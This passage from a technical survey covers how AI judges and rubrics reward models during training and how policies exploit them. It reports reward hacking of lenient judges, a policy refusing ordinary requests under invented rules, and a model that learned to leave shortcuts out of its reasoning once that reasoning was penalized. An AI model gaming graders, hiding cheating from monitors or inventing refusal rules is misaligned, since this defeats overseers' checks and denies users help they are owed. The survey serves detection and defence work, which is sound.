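A developer can look for this weakness before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

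The harm was not the same in every subject. Two AI judges compared trained and untrained answers without a rubric:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rejected the trained model in medicine and overwhelmingly chose it for writing. Rubrics may have improved the writing, or the policy may have picked up a style that AI judges like. Without human readers, we can't tell which from these figures. The judges disagreed over science, which is a reason not to rely on one judge to decide whether a rubric has worked.

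### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Each measurement of the exploitation rate requires three expensive models. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap, which compares how the policy writes when given the rubric with how it writes without it.

At each check, the policy sees the rubric alongside the prompt and writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts. A program then calculates how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

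gap = average of [ℓ(answer, given the prompt) − ℓ(answer, given the prompt and rubric)]

Here ℓ is the average log probability the policy gives to the answer's tokens. Suppose ℓ is −0.6 with the rubric and −1.0 without it, a gap of −0.4. If training raises the value without the rubric to −0.8, the gap narrows to −0.2. A gap near zero means the policy has learned to write much as it would with the rubric, even when it can't see it.

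The rubric-guided answers make a good target because they score far higher on the rubrics. The panel gave the original model 0.75 when it could see the medical rubrics and 0.25 when it could not. Training against GPT-4o-mini never raised the score without rubrics above 0.38.

In all four runs the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, it kept narrowing until the end. With GPT-4o-mini, it stopped narrowing partway through, presumably because the policy had started learning habits that pleased the judge but didn't appear in rubric-guided answers. The training reward kept rising and gave no such warning. These are the steps at which each measure peaked in the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini:

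| Policy | Self-internalization gap closest to zero | Panel's score highest |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | step 250 | step 250 |
| 14B | step 200 | step 200 |
| 32B | step 325 | step 400 |

The exact matches are partly luck, because the panel's score hardly changed around its peak. For the 7B policy, the score was 0.379 at both steps 250 and 350. For the same reason, stopping at the right moment would have saved at most about two points of the panel's score.

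A more serious limit is that the gap measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept improving even though the panel, when judging without the rubric, preferred the original model to the trained policy. The gap can therefore help detect a judge that misreads the rubric, but not a rubric that omits something important.

### Finding when reward hacking began

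It is hard to test a detector on ordinary training runs, because nobody knows when the hacking started. Wang and colleagues created runs with a known answer by adding a bias to the judge themselves:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 · b

Here b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The four types of feature were particular words, a certain tone, self-praise and a fixed layout. The researchers defined the start of hacking as the first step at which the reward had diverged from the ordinary score and the feature was common among the top-scoring answers.

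They trained Qwen3-4B with each type of bias on two datasets. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It began sooner when good answers tended to contain the feature early in training. In that case, rewarding good answers also spreads the feature, even before the bonus has much effect. This pattern comes from only six runs and needs further testing, but it suggests that a policy may find a bias especially easily if it favours a feature common in good answers, such as a polite closing.

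Next they built an AI agent to find when the exploitation started, using the training logs. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the ordinary score or the bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed which habit had spread, counted how often it appeared at several points in training, and then searched the period when it became common. A person checking a run by hand could follow the same steps.

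The better of two versions missed the start by an average of 20 steps and cost about five cents a run. General coding agents missed it by 33 to 70 steps. Simpler monitors, which checked sampled steps one at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Giving them the reward as well didn't help, which suggests that the comparison over time is what matters.

The agent was better at identifying when the change happened than why. For example, in the run with a bias towards a certain tone, it attributed the change to padding with commentary. The comparison also covered only runs in which hacking had occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

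Unlike the exploitation rate, this method needs no panel of stronger judges. But it depends on a visible habit that spreads, and the misread criteria in Scale AI's study may not produce one, because an answer that meets half of a requirement looks different for every prompt. A developer worried about that kind of error would still need a stronger judge to check individual marks.

### Testing rubrics before training

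All these measures except the edited answers require a policy that is being trained. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests the rubric itself, using 169 tasks that call for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to say that the evidence doesn't support it. Each task has a list of claims that an honest answer may and may not make, and the model writing the rubric doesn't see this list.

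After that model writes a rubric, Claude Opus 5 reads it and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric, and Claude Opus 5 checks the designed answer against the list of permitted claims. The rubric counts as exploited if the designed answer breaks the rules and scores at least as high as the honest one.

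One task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, prevents COVID-19, using evidence that included no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that no trial existed. The designed answer gave that figure and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36. The rubric rewarded a false inference rather than just omitting something, so a judge that followed it perfectly would have made the same mistake.

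Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks, and the share exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 especially hard tasks, it ranged from 36% to 98%. The researchers had chosen most of these 45 tasks because at least two of three reference models failed on them, so the second range is weak evidence about ordinary prompts.

Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of evidence lowered exploitation rates on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Rubrics made directly from the lists of permitted claims were never exploited in 45 attempts. This is largely expected, since the same lists decided which answers broke the rules, but it does show that a suitable rubric can reward honesty on these tasks. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective rubrics before training begins.

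The measured exploitation rate depends heavily on which model checks for broken rules. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the checking model. The rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. No person has determined which model is right, so a rate from this test means little unless the checking model is named.

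The test also measures what happens when a capable model deliberately tries to exploit the rubric, whereas a policy in training has to find a weakness by chance. In a small trial without an attacker, another model wrote five answers to each of 18 tasks without seeing the rubric. At least one answer was honest in 13 of the tasks, and in all 13 the rubric ranked an honest answer first. With so few tasks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 20%. Reinforcement learning also searches much more extensively than choosing among five answers does, and Qin and colleagues trained no policies, so neither the test nor the trial predicts how often training would find these flaws.

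## Using judges to train and test for safe behaviour

Alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend, was one of the first uses for AI judges. No program can reliably tell whether an answer about household chemicals would protect a reader or help a poisoner. Judge errors also matter more in alignment than in essay grading, because dangerous answers are rare and serious, and the judge that certifies a model as safe often resembles the one that trained it.

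### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's early assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects at all because its human raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harm with AI feedback based on 16 short written principles.

The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would explain how to break into a neighbour's wifi. They asked it to criticize its own answer under a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it. In their example, the model's critique said the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy, and its new answer advised against it. They collected four rewrites for each of 182,831 prompts and fine-tuned another model on them, along with ordinary helpful answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the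 rewrites were generally less harmful. With large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference.

Reinforcement learning then followed the RLAIF pipeline described earlier. The judge compared pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model according to one of the principles. Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on the judge's probabilities and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

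The researchers also tried a judge that reasoned step by step. Reasoning made the larger models clearly more accurate on 438 test comparisons, but it also led the judge to assign nearly 100% probability to every choice it made, and policies trained on its labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which kept its choices but removed most of its confidence. Under the preference formula used for reward models, a label of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points between the scores of two answers, while a label of 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.4.

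Crowdworkers rated the resulting models less harmful than one trained on human labels. However, the comparison favours the new method because these crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the raters who supplied the older model's training data had simply chosen the more harmless answer. The improvement may therefore come partly from clearer instructions. This still supports using written principles, since a developer can change a sentence much faster than it can collect new labels.

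With too much training, the policies became harsh or included stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", in most answers to hostile prompts. Rewording the principles and using a different principle for each label both seemed to help.

### Teaching the policy the rules

In Constitutional AI, the final model has to infer the constitution's principles from labels and rewritten answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a reasoning model the text of the safety policy itself.

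OpenAI first trains the model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then adds the relevant part of the safety policy to each prompt and collects the model's chains of thought and answers. A judge that is also given the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the prompts in the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on those examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, the same judge supplies a reward during reinforcement learning. People write the policy but don't label any answers.

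In one example, a user disguised a request for untraceable payments with a simple cipher. OpenAI's o1 decoded it, recognized the attempt to get around the rules, and refused. On public tests, o1 was better than GPT-4o and the other models OpenAI tried at resisting such tricks while rarely refusing harmless requests.

If the same judge filters the fine-tuning data and provides the reward for reinforcement learning, its mistakes can do harm twice. If it wrongly approves a type of unsafe answer, fine-tuning makes that type more common, and reinforcement learning then rewards it. In the exposure formula that Lyu and colleagues used to predict reward hacking, the filter raises the starting rate of the answers for which the judge has a high false-positive rate.

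Deliberative alignment differs from Constitutional AI mainly in that the model being trained learns the rules itself and reasons about them before answering. Outside accounts tend to simplify this. For example, the blog essay *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* calls the method Constitutional AI plus chain of thought, but Bai and colleagues had already tried a judge that reasoned in their work on Constitutional AI.

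### Rewarding safe help

OpenAI later changed what its judges reward. Training a model to refuse or comply works badly when the purpose of a request is unclear, such as a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain the reward they used for GPT-5. Two AI graders, which OpenAI calls reward models, score each answer from 0 to 1. One assesses safety under the written policy (s) and the other helpfulness (h). The reward is

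r = h · s

Suppose the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. Full instructions that score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety get a reward of 0.09. General safety advice that scores 0.6 and 1 gets 0.6, and a bare refusal that scores 0.1 and 1 gets 0.1, so the policy learns to give the safety advice. But if the safety grader misses the danger and gives the full instructions 0.8, their reward rises to 0.72, the highest of the three. The policy then learns to give the most dangerous answer because it scored highest for helpfulness.

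A low helpfulness score should also discourage needless refusals, but the helpfulness grader gives credit for clear, well-reasoned refusals as well as for direct help. Liu and colleagues' policy, which refused ordinary requests under an invented rule, might therefore earn a high reward here too if the grader treated the rule as real.

To test the result, Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model grade answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. It rated GPT-5 safer than the older o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. The grader applied the same written policy as the safety reward, so the test couldn't reveal a flaw in that policy.

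The researchers therefore also asked people to judge answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them the policy. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and less helpful in 32%. GPT-5 and o3 differ in more than their safety training, so a comparison of two models that differed only in that training is better evidence about the reward. With the new method, the reviewers rated 90% of answers safe, compared with 87% with the old one.

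Human review of this kind provides a check on the AI graders, but OpenAI chose reviewers with a good record on office and professional tasks, who could easily miss a dangerous detail in an answer about virology. For 620 biology prompts, the researchers relied on an AI grader. Of the answers it labelled unsafe, it rated 14.7% of GPT-5's and 42.7% of o3's as moderately or highly harmful.

### What the companies disclose

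OpenAI's account of GPT-5 is unusually specific about the role of AI graders in training, though it dates from August 2025 and newer models may be trained with a different reward. On testing, Anthropic (2025) published the prompts for an automated auditor of its models' behaviour, and for the judge that works with it, in a pilot risk report. The report also discusses how early alignment evaluations influenced training. Any such influence makes later results on the same tests less independent, even if nobody trained on the test prompts.

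Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers tests for cheating and for specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. It also covers independent tests of the model's potential for misuse in biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and manipulation.

These documents show that AI graders are used in both training and testing, but not that any company used the same judge to train a released model and then to certify it. A company's judges may share weaknesses, because they often apply the same policy and may come from the same family of models, but this is an outsider's inference.

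### When similar judges train and certify

Suppose 10% of a model's answers to risky prompts are unsafe and the judge misses a fifth of them, so the measured rate is 8%. Training then removes every unsafe answer that the judge can recognize, which lowers the measured rate to zero and the true rate to 2%. But if the model then produces more of the unsafe answers that the judge misses, the true rate can climb back to 10% while the measured rate stays at zero.

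A test judge that also missed all of these answers would report zero too. One that missed only half of them would report 1% when the true rate was 2%, and 5% when it had risen to 10%. The choice of test judge therefore matters most after training, when most of the remaining errors are ones the training judge can't detect.

Human review can expose the problem, but to rule out an unsafe rate of 1% with 95% confidence, reviewers must check about 300 randomly chosen answers and find none unsafe. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000. A company with many millions of users may need to worry about even lower rates.

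### Telling the judge what is at stake

Telling safety judges how their scores will be used may also affect those scores. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,520 fixed answers, divided equally among safe answers, subtly harmful answers, openly harmful answers and refusals. Three judges marked each answer safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, for a planned total of 18,240 judgements.

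The baseline instructions gave no consequences. The others added a note that models with low scores would undergo retraining, that they would be shut down permanently, or that models with high scores would go out to millions of users. The measure was the change in the share of answers marked unsafe:

ΔV = share marked unsafe with the note − share marked unsafe without it

A negative value means that the judge became more lenient. The subtly harmful answers moved most. These are the percentages of them that each judge marked unsafe on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard:

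| Benchmark and judge | No note | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| HarmBench, DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| HarmBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| WildGuard, Qwen2.5-72B | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| WildGuard, DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| WildGuard, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

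The headline result is the largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, for the small DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning judge. In their summary, Gupta and colleagues link this drop to retraining and shutdown, but it came from the note about deployment. The same judge's rate fell by 7.1 points when the threat was retraining and by only 2.3 when it was shutdown.

This pattern doesn't fit the idea that judges were protecting other models, since shutdown should then have had the largest effect. The researchers had also expected the prospect of deployment to make judges stricter. They suggest that any mention of high stakes makes a judge avoid conflict. A simpler possibility is that any extra text about an evaluation makes these judges more lenient. The baseline had no such text, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A note of similar length describing an evaluation without consequences would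 have separated them.

The average effect is small and uneven. Across all four types of answer, the notes lowered the share marked unsafe by about 2.7 points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard, according to the paper's detailed results. With the deployment note, the reasoning judge was more lenient on HarmBench but stricter on every type of answer in WildGuard. This judge's 9.8-point peak is the largest of many comparisons, each with at most 150 answers and a single verdict per answer. Because its verdicts were also partly random, a repeat would probably find a smaller effect.

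Still, the overall shift towards leniency is unlikely to be due to chance. Across the 72 combinations of judge, answer type, note and safety benchmark, the judge became more lenient in 46, stricter in 16, and didn't change in 10. Greater leniency wasn't always a mistake. Qwen wrongly marked 7.3% of the safe HarmBench answers as unsafe with a note, down from 10% without one.

Gupta and colleagues also searched the reasoning judge's chains of thought for signs that it had considered the consequences, and report finding none in 4,560. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because they searched only for keywords, which would miss an indirect reference. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which a judge could easily use when discussing drugs or weapons, so finding none at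 all could mean the search was faulty. Many of this judge's results are missing from the third benchmark, MT-Bench, where the detailed tables cover only 9 to 13 answers in each reported group instead of 80.

None of the three judges was a leading commercial model, so the size of the effect in a company's own safety tests is unknown. A developer can easily avoid the risk by leaving the consequences out of the judge's instructions.

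### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

A policy's chain of thought can help a developer catch cheating, because the shortcuts a model takes often appear there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests Google designed to elicit such sabotage.

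They also describe a separate training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

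If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% increase applies to shortcuts as a whole, it would have left 11 of 100 unmentioned at the start and 46 of 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. With a monitor that counted suspicious words, cheating would have appeared to fall by more than half.

A model can learn to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning without planning to deceive anyone. If two attempts use the same shortcut and only one mentions it, a grader that reads the reasoning will probably penalize the one that does. Reinforcement learning then makes unmentioned shortcuts more common, whether or not it also makes honest work more common.

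In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible in this way, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in cheating, because cheating can increase during training without any such penalty. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to a larger one.

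Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 follows the same principle, since both graders are given only the prompt and the final answer. But hiding the reasoning from the grader does not guarantee candid reasoning. Even at the start of Google's run, the model did not mention about one shortcut in nine, so counting cheating only from what models write will miss some of it.

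## Making training against a judge safer

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, neither a larger non-reasoning judge nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented reward hacking. A team can better guard against this by testing the judge on bad answers before training, then comparing its scores with those of a better judge and human readers during training.

### Testing the judge on near-empty answers

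The simplest test is to give the judge answers that are certainly wrong and count how many it accepts. Some of these should have almost no content, because a policy can learn to produce such answers if the judge accepts them. In one training run described by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, the policy stopped solving problems and its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, containing only short phrases of the kind that introduce a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted them even though it had a reference answer to compare them with.

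The researchers then tried ten near-empty answers on other judges. Some were blank or contained only punctuation, and the rest were generic opening phrases in several languages. They used questions from five datasets, three of them in maths. These are the judges' false-positive rates, averaged over all the combinations of answer and dataset, with the highest rate for any one combination:

| Judge | Average | Highest |
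|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with near-empty answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An ordinary test would have missed this weakness. On normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human verdicts at a kappa of 0.88. It was also the judge that accepted none of the wrong factual answers in the small check by Yang, Zang and colleagues.

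Asking the judges to reason did not reliably help. With step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over five runs, the average rate fell to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better in maths. On GSM8K, it lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6% to zero, perhaps because the judge then had only the answer and the reference to compare. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question to mark such answers.

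### Retraining the judge

To make a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 answers that Qwen2.5-72B had marked right or wrong. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution to each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it a wrong answer. They checked that none of the added sentences matched the ten test answers, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples.

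The last two rows of the table show the effect of adding the near-empty examples. Fine-tuning on the original 160,000 examples had already lowered the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, so the additions helped mainly in the worst case. They did no visible harm to ordinary judging, as the kappa with human labels on 500 answers was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without them.

The retrained judge's low rates apply only to near-empty answers. They don't show that it would reject an invented rule or a plausible solution with an arithmetic mistake. The researchers also found new near-empty answers automatically, by searching for phrases similar in meaning to the ones they already had, so a developer can't expect to list them all.

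Newer models are not uniformly safer. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models from 2026, with reasoning switched off, on 14 types of bad answer to 471 maths problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each type on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted one near-empty answer on 84.7% of problems and each of the other types on at most 3.2%. An average over the 14 types would make that judge look fairly safe, but a model trained against it needs only one flaw to exploit.

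To decide which flaws matter, a developer also needs to sample the policy and calculate each flaw's exposure, the number of wrongly accepted answers to expect per training step. In their main runs, Lyu and colleagues saw no pattern with an exposure below 1.9 take hold, though that threshold would probably differ in another set-up. In two further runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had been exploiting a different one and did so again. When they blocked the flaw that a policy was using, it soon found another. A team should therefore repeat the audit after each repair. All the audits in the study together took about 12 hours on one small GPU, while a single training run took about five hours on a much larger one.

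### Comparing two judges during training

An audit can cover only the flaws someone has thought of, so the team also needs a reference judge whose scores are never used as the reward. *Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked the policy's answers to 1,000 prompts from a separate benchmark. Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so it was too expensive to mark every training answer.

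The two scores rose together until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Over the next 360 steps of training, GPT-4o-mini's score for the policy kept rising, to 72%, while Claude's fell.

GPT-4o-mini gave higher scores than the other judge from the start, so a gap between their scores did not by itself indicate a problem. If a judge is always lenient by the same amount, its scores still rise and fall with the other judge's. The warning sign is a reference score that levels off or falls while the training score climbs.

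A reference judge is safer if it comes from a different model family than both the policy and the training judge. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) compared judges of computer-generated proofs on 100 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly accepted its own family's answers 9.6 percentage points more often than other models' answers, and Gemini 3 Flash did so by 7.7 points. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such favouritism. Because judges differ in this way, the team still has to test the particular judge, even if it comes from a different family.

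Adding more judges helps, though they can make the same mistakes. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), manipulated inputs still misled panels of three models about 39% of the time, panels of five about 27%, and panels of seven about 19%. Zhou's maths policy learned to give wrong answers that Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted.

### Reading samples and deciding when to stop

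People therefore have to read some of the answers. A random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including a trick found in 5% of answers, but only a 39% chance of including one found in 1%. They should compare answers from early and late in training, as Wang and colleagues' detection agent did, because a habit that looks harmless in one answer is easier to notice once most answers have it.

Here is how the checks might look in one run. The numbers are invented. Both judges mark the same 300 test answers every 40 steps, and people mark 50 of them without seeing the judges' verdicts:

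| Step | Training judge accepts | Reference judge accepts | People accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 36% | 17 of 50 |
| 40 | 52% | 47% | 22 of 50 |
| 80 | 61% | 54% | 26 of 50 |
| 120 | 70% | 58% | 28 of 50 |
| 160 | 81% | 57% | 25 of 50 |
| 200 | 92% | 51% | 19 of 50 |

At step 120 the judges' scores are 12 points apart, up from 4 at the start, but the reference score is still rising, so there is no reason to stop. At step 160 the reference score has fallen by one point, far less than its margin of error of nearly 6 points. A reasonable rule is to stop after two checks in a row without a new high in the reference score, if the training score has kept rising. Under this rule, the team would stop at step 200 and go back to the version from step 120. That would waste 80 steps, but stopping at the first dip would end many runs that were still improving.

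The human marks are too few to measure quality precisely. They are mainly useful for catching a failure that both judges miss, which this table doesn't show. Suppose the reference score had kept rising, to 66% and then 78%, while people accepted 25 and then 19 of the 50 answers. Both judges' scores would have been improving, and only the human marks would have revealed the problem. This is roughly what happened with the policy that refused ordinary requests under invented rules, and reading even a few of its outputs would have exposed the trick. If readers find such a trick spreading, the team should stop training at once, whatever the judges' scores.

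Choosing the version of the policy with the highest reference score makes that score too high, as it does with a benchmark. If the six versions in the table were equally good, the score would be too high by about 3.6 points on average. The problem gets worse if the team keeps changing the training set-up until a run scores well with the reference judge, because the team will discard policies that fool only the training judge and may keep one that fools both. The final test therefore needs new prompts, and it needs to be scored by people or a judge that had no part in choosing the policy.

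### Stronger checks on some training answers

Monitoring shows when to stop training, but it doesn't correct the reward. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a limited number of resource-intensive checks during GRPO. The researchers trained policies on coding and arithmetic tasks using a lightweight program check that the policies had already learned to cheat. They used a stricter program to inspect some of the answers that passed. At the start, about a quarter of the answers were cheats.

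Their method begins with the groups in which the fewest answers passed. GRPO gives a lone accepted answer a very large advantage, so catching a cheat there makes the most difference. If the cheap check gives a reward of a for a pass and b for a fail, a cheat that the strict check catches gets

c = 2b − a

In the coding task, a was 3.5 and b was 0.5, so the penalty was −2.5. If every passing answer in a group is a cheat, lowering their rewards to 0.5 gives every answer in the group the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from it. A penalty of −2.5 instead reverses every advantage, so the policy learns to avoid the cheat as strongly as it would have learned to repeat it.

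On the coding task, the researchers allowed strict checks on about a third of the answers that passed. When they started with the groups that had the fewest passes, cheating fell close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order, with the same penalty, 36% to 52% of answers involved cheating late in training. Random order also used about twice as many strict checks in total, because cheating kept the number of passes high. When a caught cheat got only the ordinary failing reward, starting with the groups with the fewest passes was no better than random order.

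The method assumes that the strict check is reliable and that its errors don't depend on the policy. A hidden test suite comes close to meeting both assumptions, but a stronger AI judge may not, because a policy can learn to fool it too. The strict checks also become part of the reward, so a judge used for them can no longer serve as the independent reference.

### Varying the criteria

When a rubric supplies the reward, the policy can look for an easy way to meet criteria that never change. For example, a tidy summary at the top of every answer might always earn credit for good organization. *Rubric Dropout* makes such shortcuts less reliable by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step:

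R = Σ m · w · g / Σ m · w

As before, w is a criterion's weight and g is the judge's mark; m is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. If half of ten criteria are dropped, the same five count for all 16 answers to a prompt, and the next step draws a new set. The judge still marks the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

These are Claude's scores for the larger policies. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600:

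| Policy and subject | Best score, no dropout | Late score, no dropout | Late score, about 30% dropped | Late score, about 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the best score of the 8B policy trained without dropout was about ten points higher than the late-training scores of the policies trained with it. Part of that gap is luck, because the best score is the highest of about 30, but the gap is too large for luck to explain most of it. Stopping at the right time therefore mattered more than dropout. A team can do both, and dropout makes stopping late less harmful.

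The medical gains are uncertain. A 4B policy with half the criteria dropped, the only medical set-up that the researchers ran twice, scored 26.2 and 23.1, against 23.2 without dropout. The 8B policy's science gains of six or seven points are less likely to be due to chance, though they come from single runs. Dropping about 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score slightly, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

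A rubric may also state the same requirement several times. If it states a requirement three times and each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, all three copies disappear together only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This raised scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons. However, the largest gain came from the 4B medical set-up, where comparing the other pair of runs would have reversed the result.

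No form of dropout can add a criterion that the rubric lacks. Dropout can also remove a criterion that should always count, such as avoiding an unsafe dose, so a team may want to exempt such criteria.

### Removing criteria that the judge marks inconsistently

*RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drops criteria that the judge marks inconsistently. At each step, the judge marks every answer five times on every criterion. Suppose four answers get 5, 5, 0 and 0 passes for stating the maximum dose, and 3, 2, 3 and 2 for suitable tone. The judge clearly tells the answers apart on the dose, but the differences on tone are no larger than random marking would produce.

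The method keeps a criterion if the real variation between answers is probably at least as large as the noise left after averaging:

variation between answers ≥ variation between repeated verdicts / K

K is the number of verdicts per answer, here 5. The researchers estimate the probability that this holds and drop the criterion if that probability is below 55%. They always keep criteria with very large weights and those with too little evidence. On HealthBench, more than 40% of the criteria were unstable during training.

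With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the method raised a 4B policy's average score on five test sets from 30.6 to 33.7, and a 30B policy's from 43.9 to 47.5. The comparison policies also trained on the average of five verdicts, so the gain came from removing criteria and not just from averaging repeated verdicts. Removing the same share of criteria at random lowered the scores. This doesn't contradict the results for dropout, because the researchers removed the same randomly chosen criteria from a prompt throughout training, so the policy got no reward for meeting them.

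The same model judged answers in both training and testing, but human experts also preferred the new policy's answers, which is stronger evidence of improvement than any of the rubric scores. In blind comparisons of the 4B policies, experts chose the new policy's answer for 72 of 100 health questions and the ordinary policy's for 9, with 19 ties. For law and finance questions, the split was 79 to 18 in favor of the new policy.

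The method is sensitive to its 55% threshold. At 40% it removed few criteria and gained less than a point, and at 70% it did worse than keeping every criterion. Repeating the verdicts also doesn't expose consistent mistakes. If the judge always accepts an invented rule and always rejects honest answers, the criterion stays in the reward.

### Updating the rubric as the policy improves

A fixed rubric can also stop being useful. In *DRACO* (2026), which trained AI agents on long tasks, the reward from fixed rubrics reached about 95% within roughly 25 steps and stayed there, which left little difference between answers to learn from. *RARE* (2026), which trained models to write video scripts, took the same version of the policy and compared further training with the old rubric to further training with a revised one. After 20 more steps, the policies trained with the revised rubric scored higher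 on all three kinds of video.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubric alongside the policy. The writer sees a group of the policy's current answers and proposes yes-or-no criteria that distinguish between them. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the writer's reward for it is proportional to

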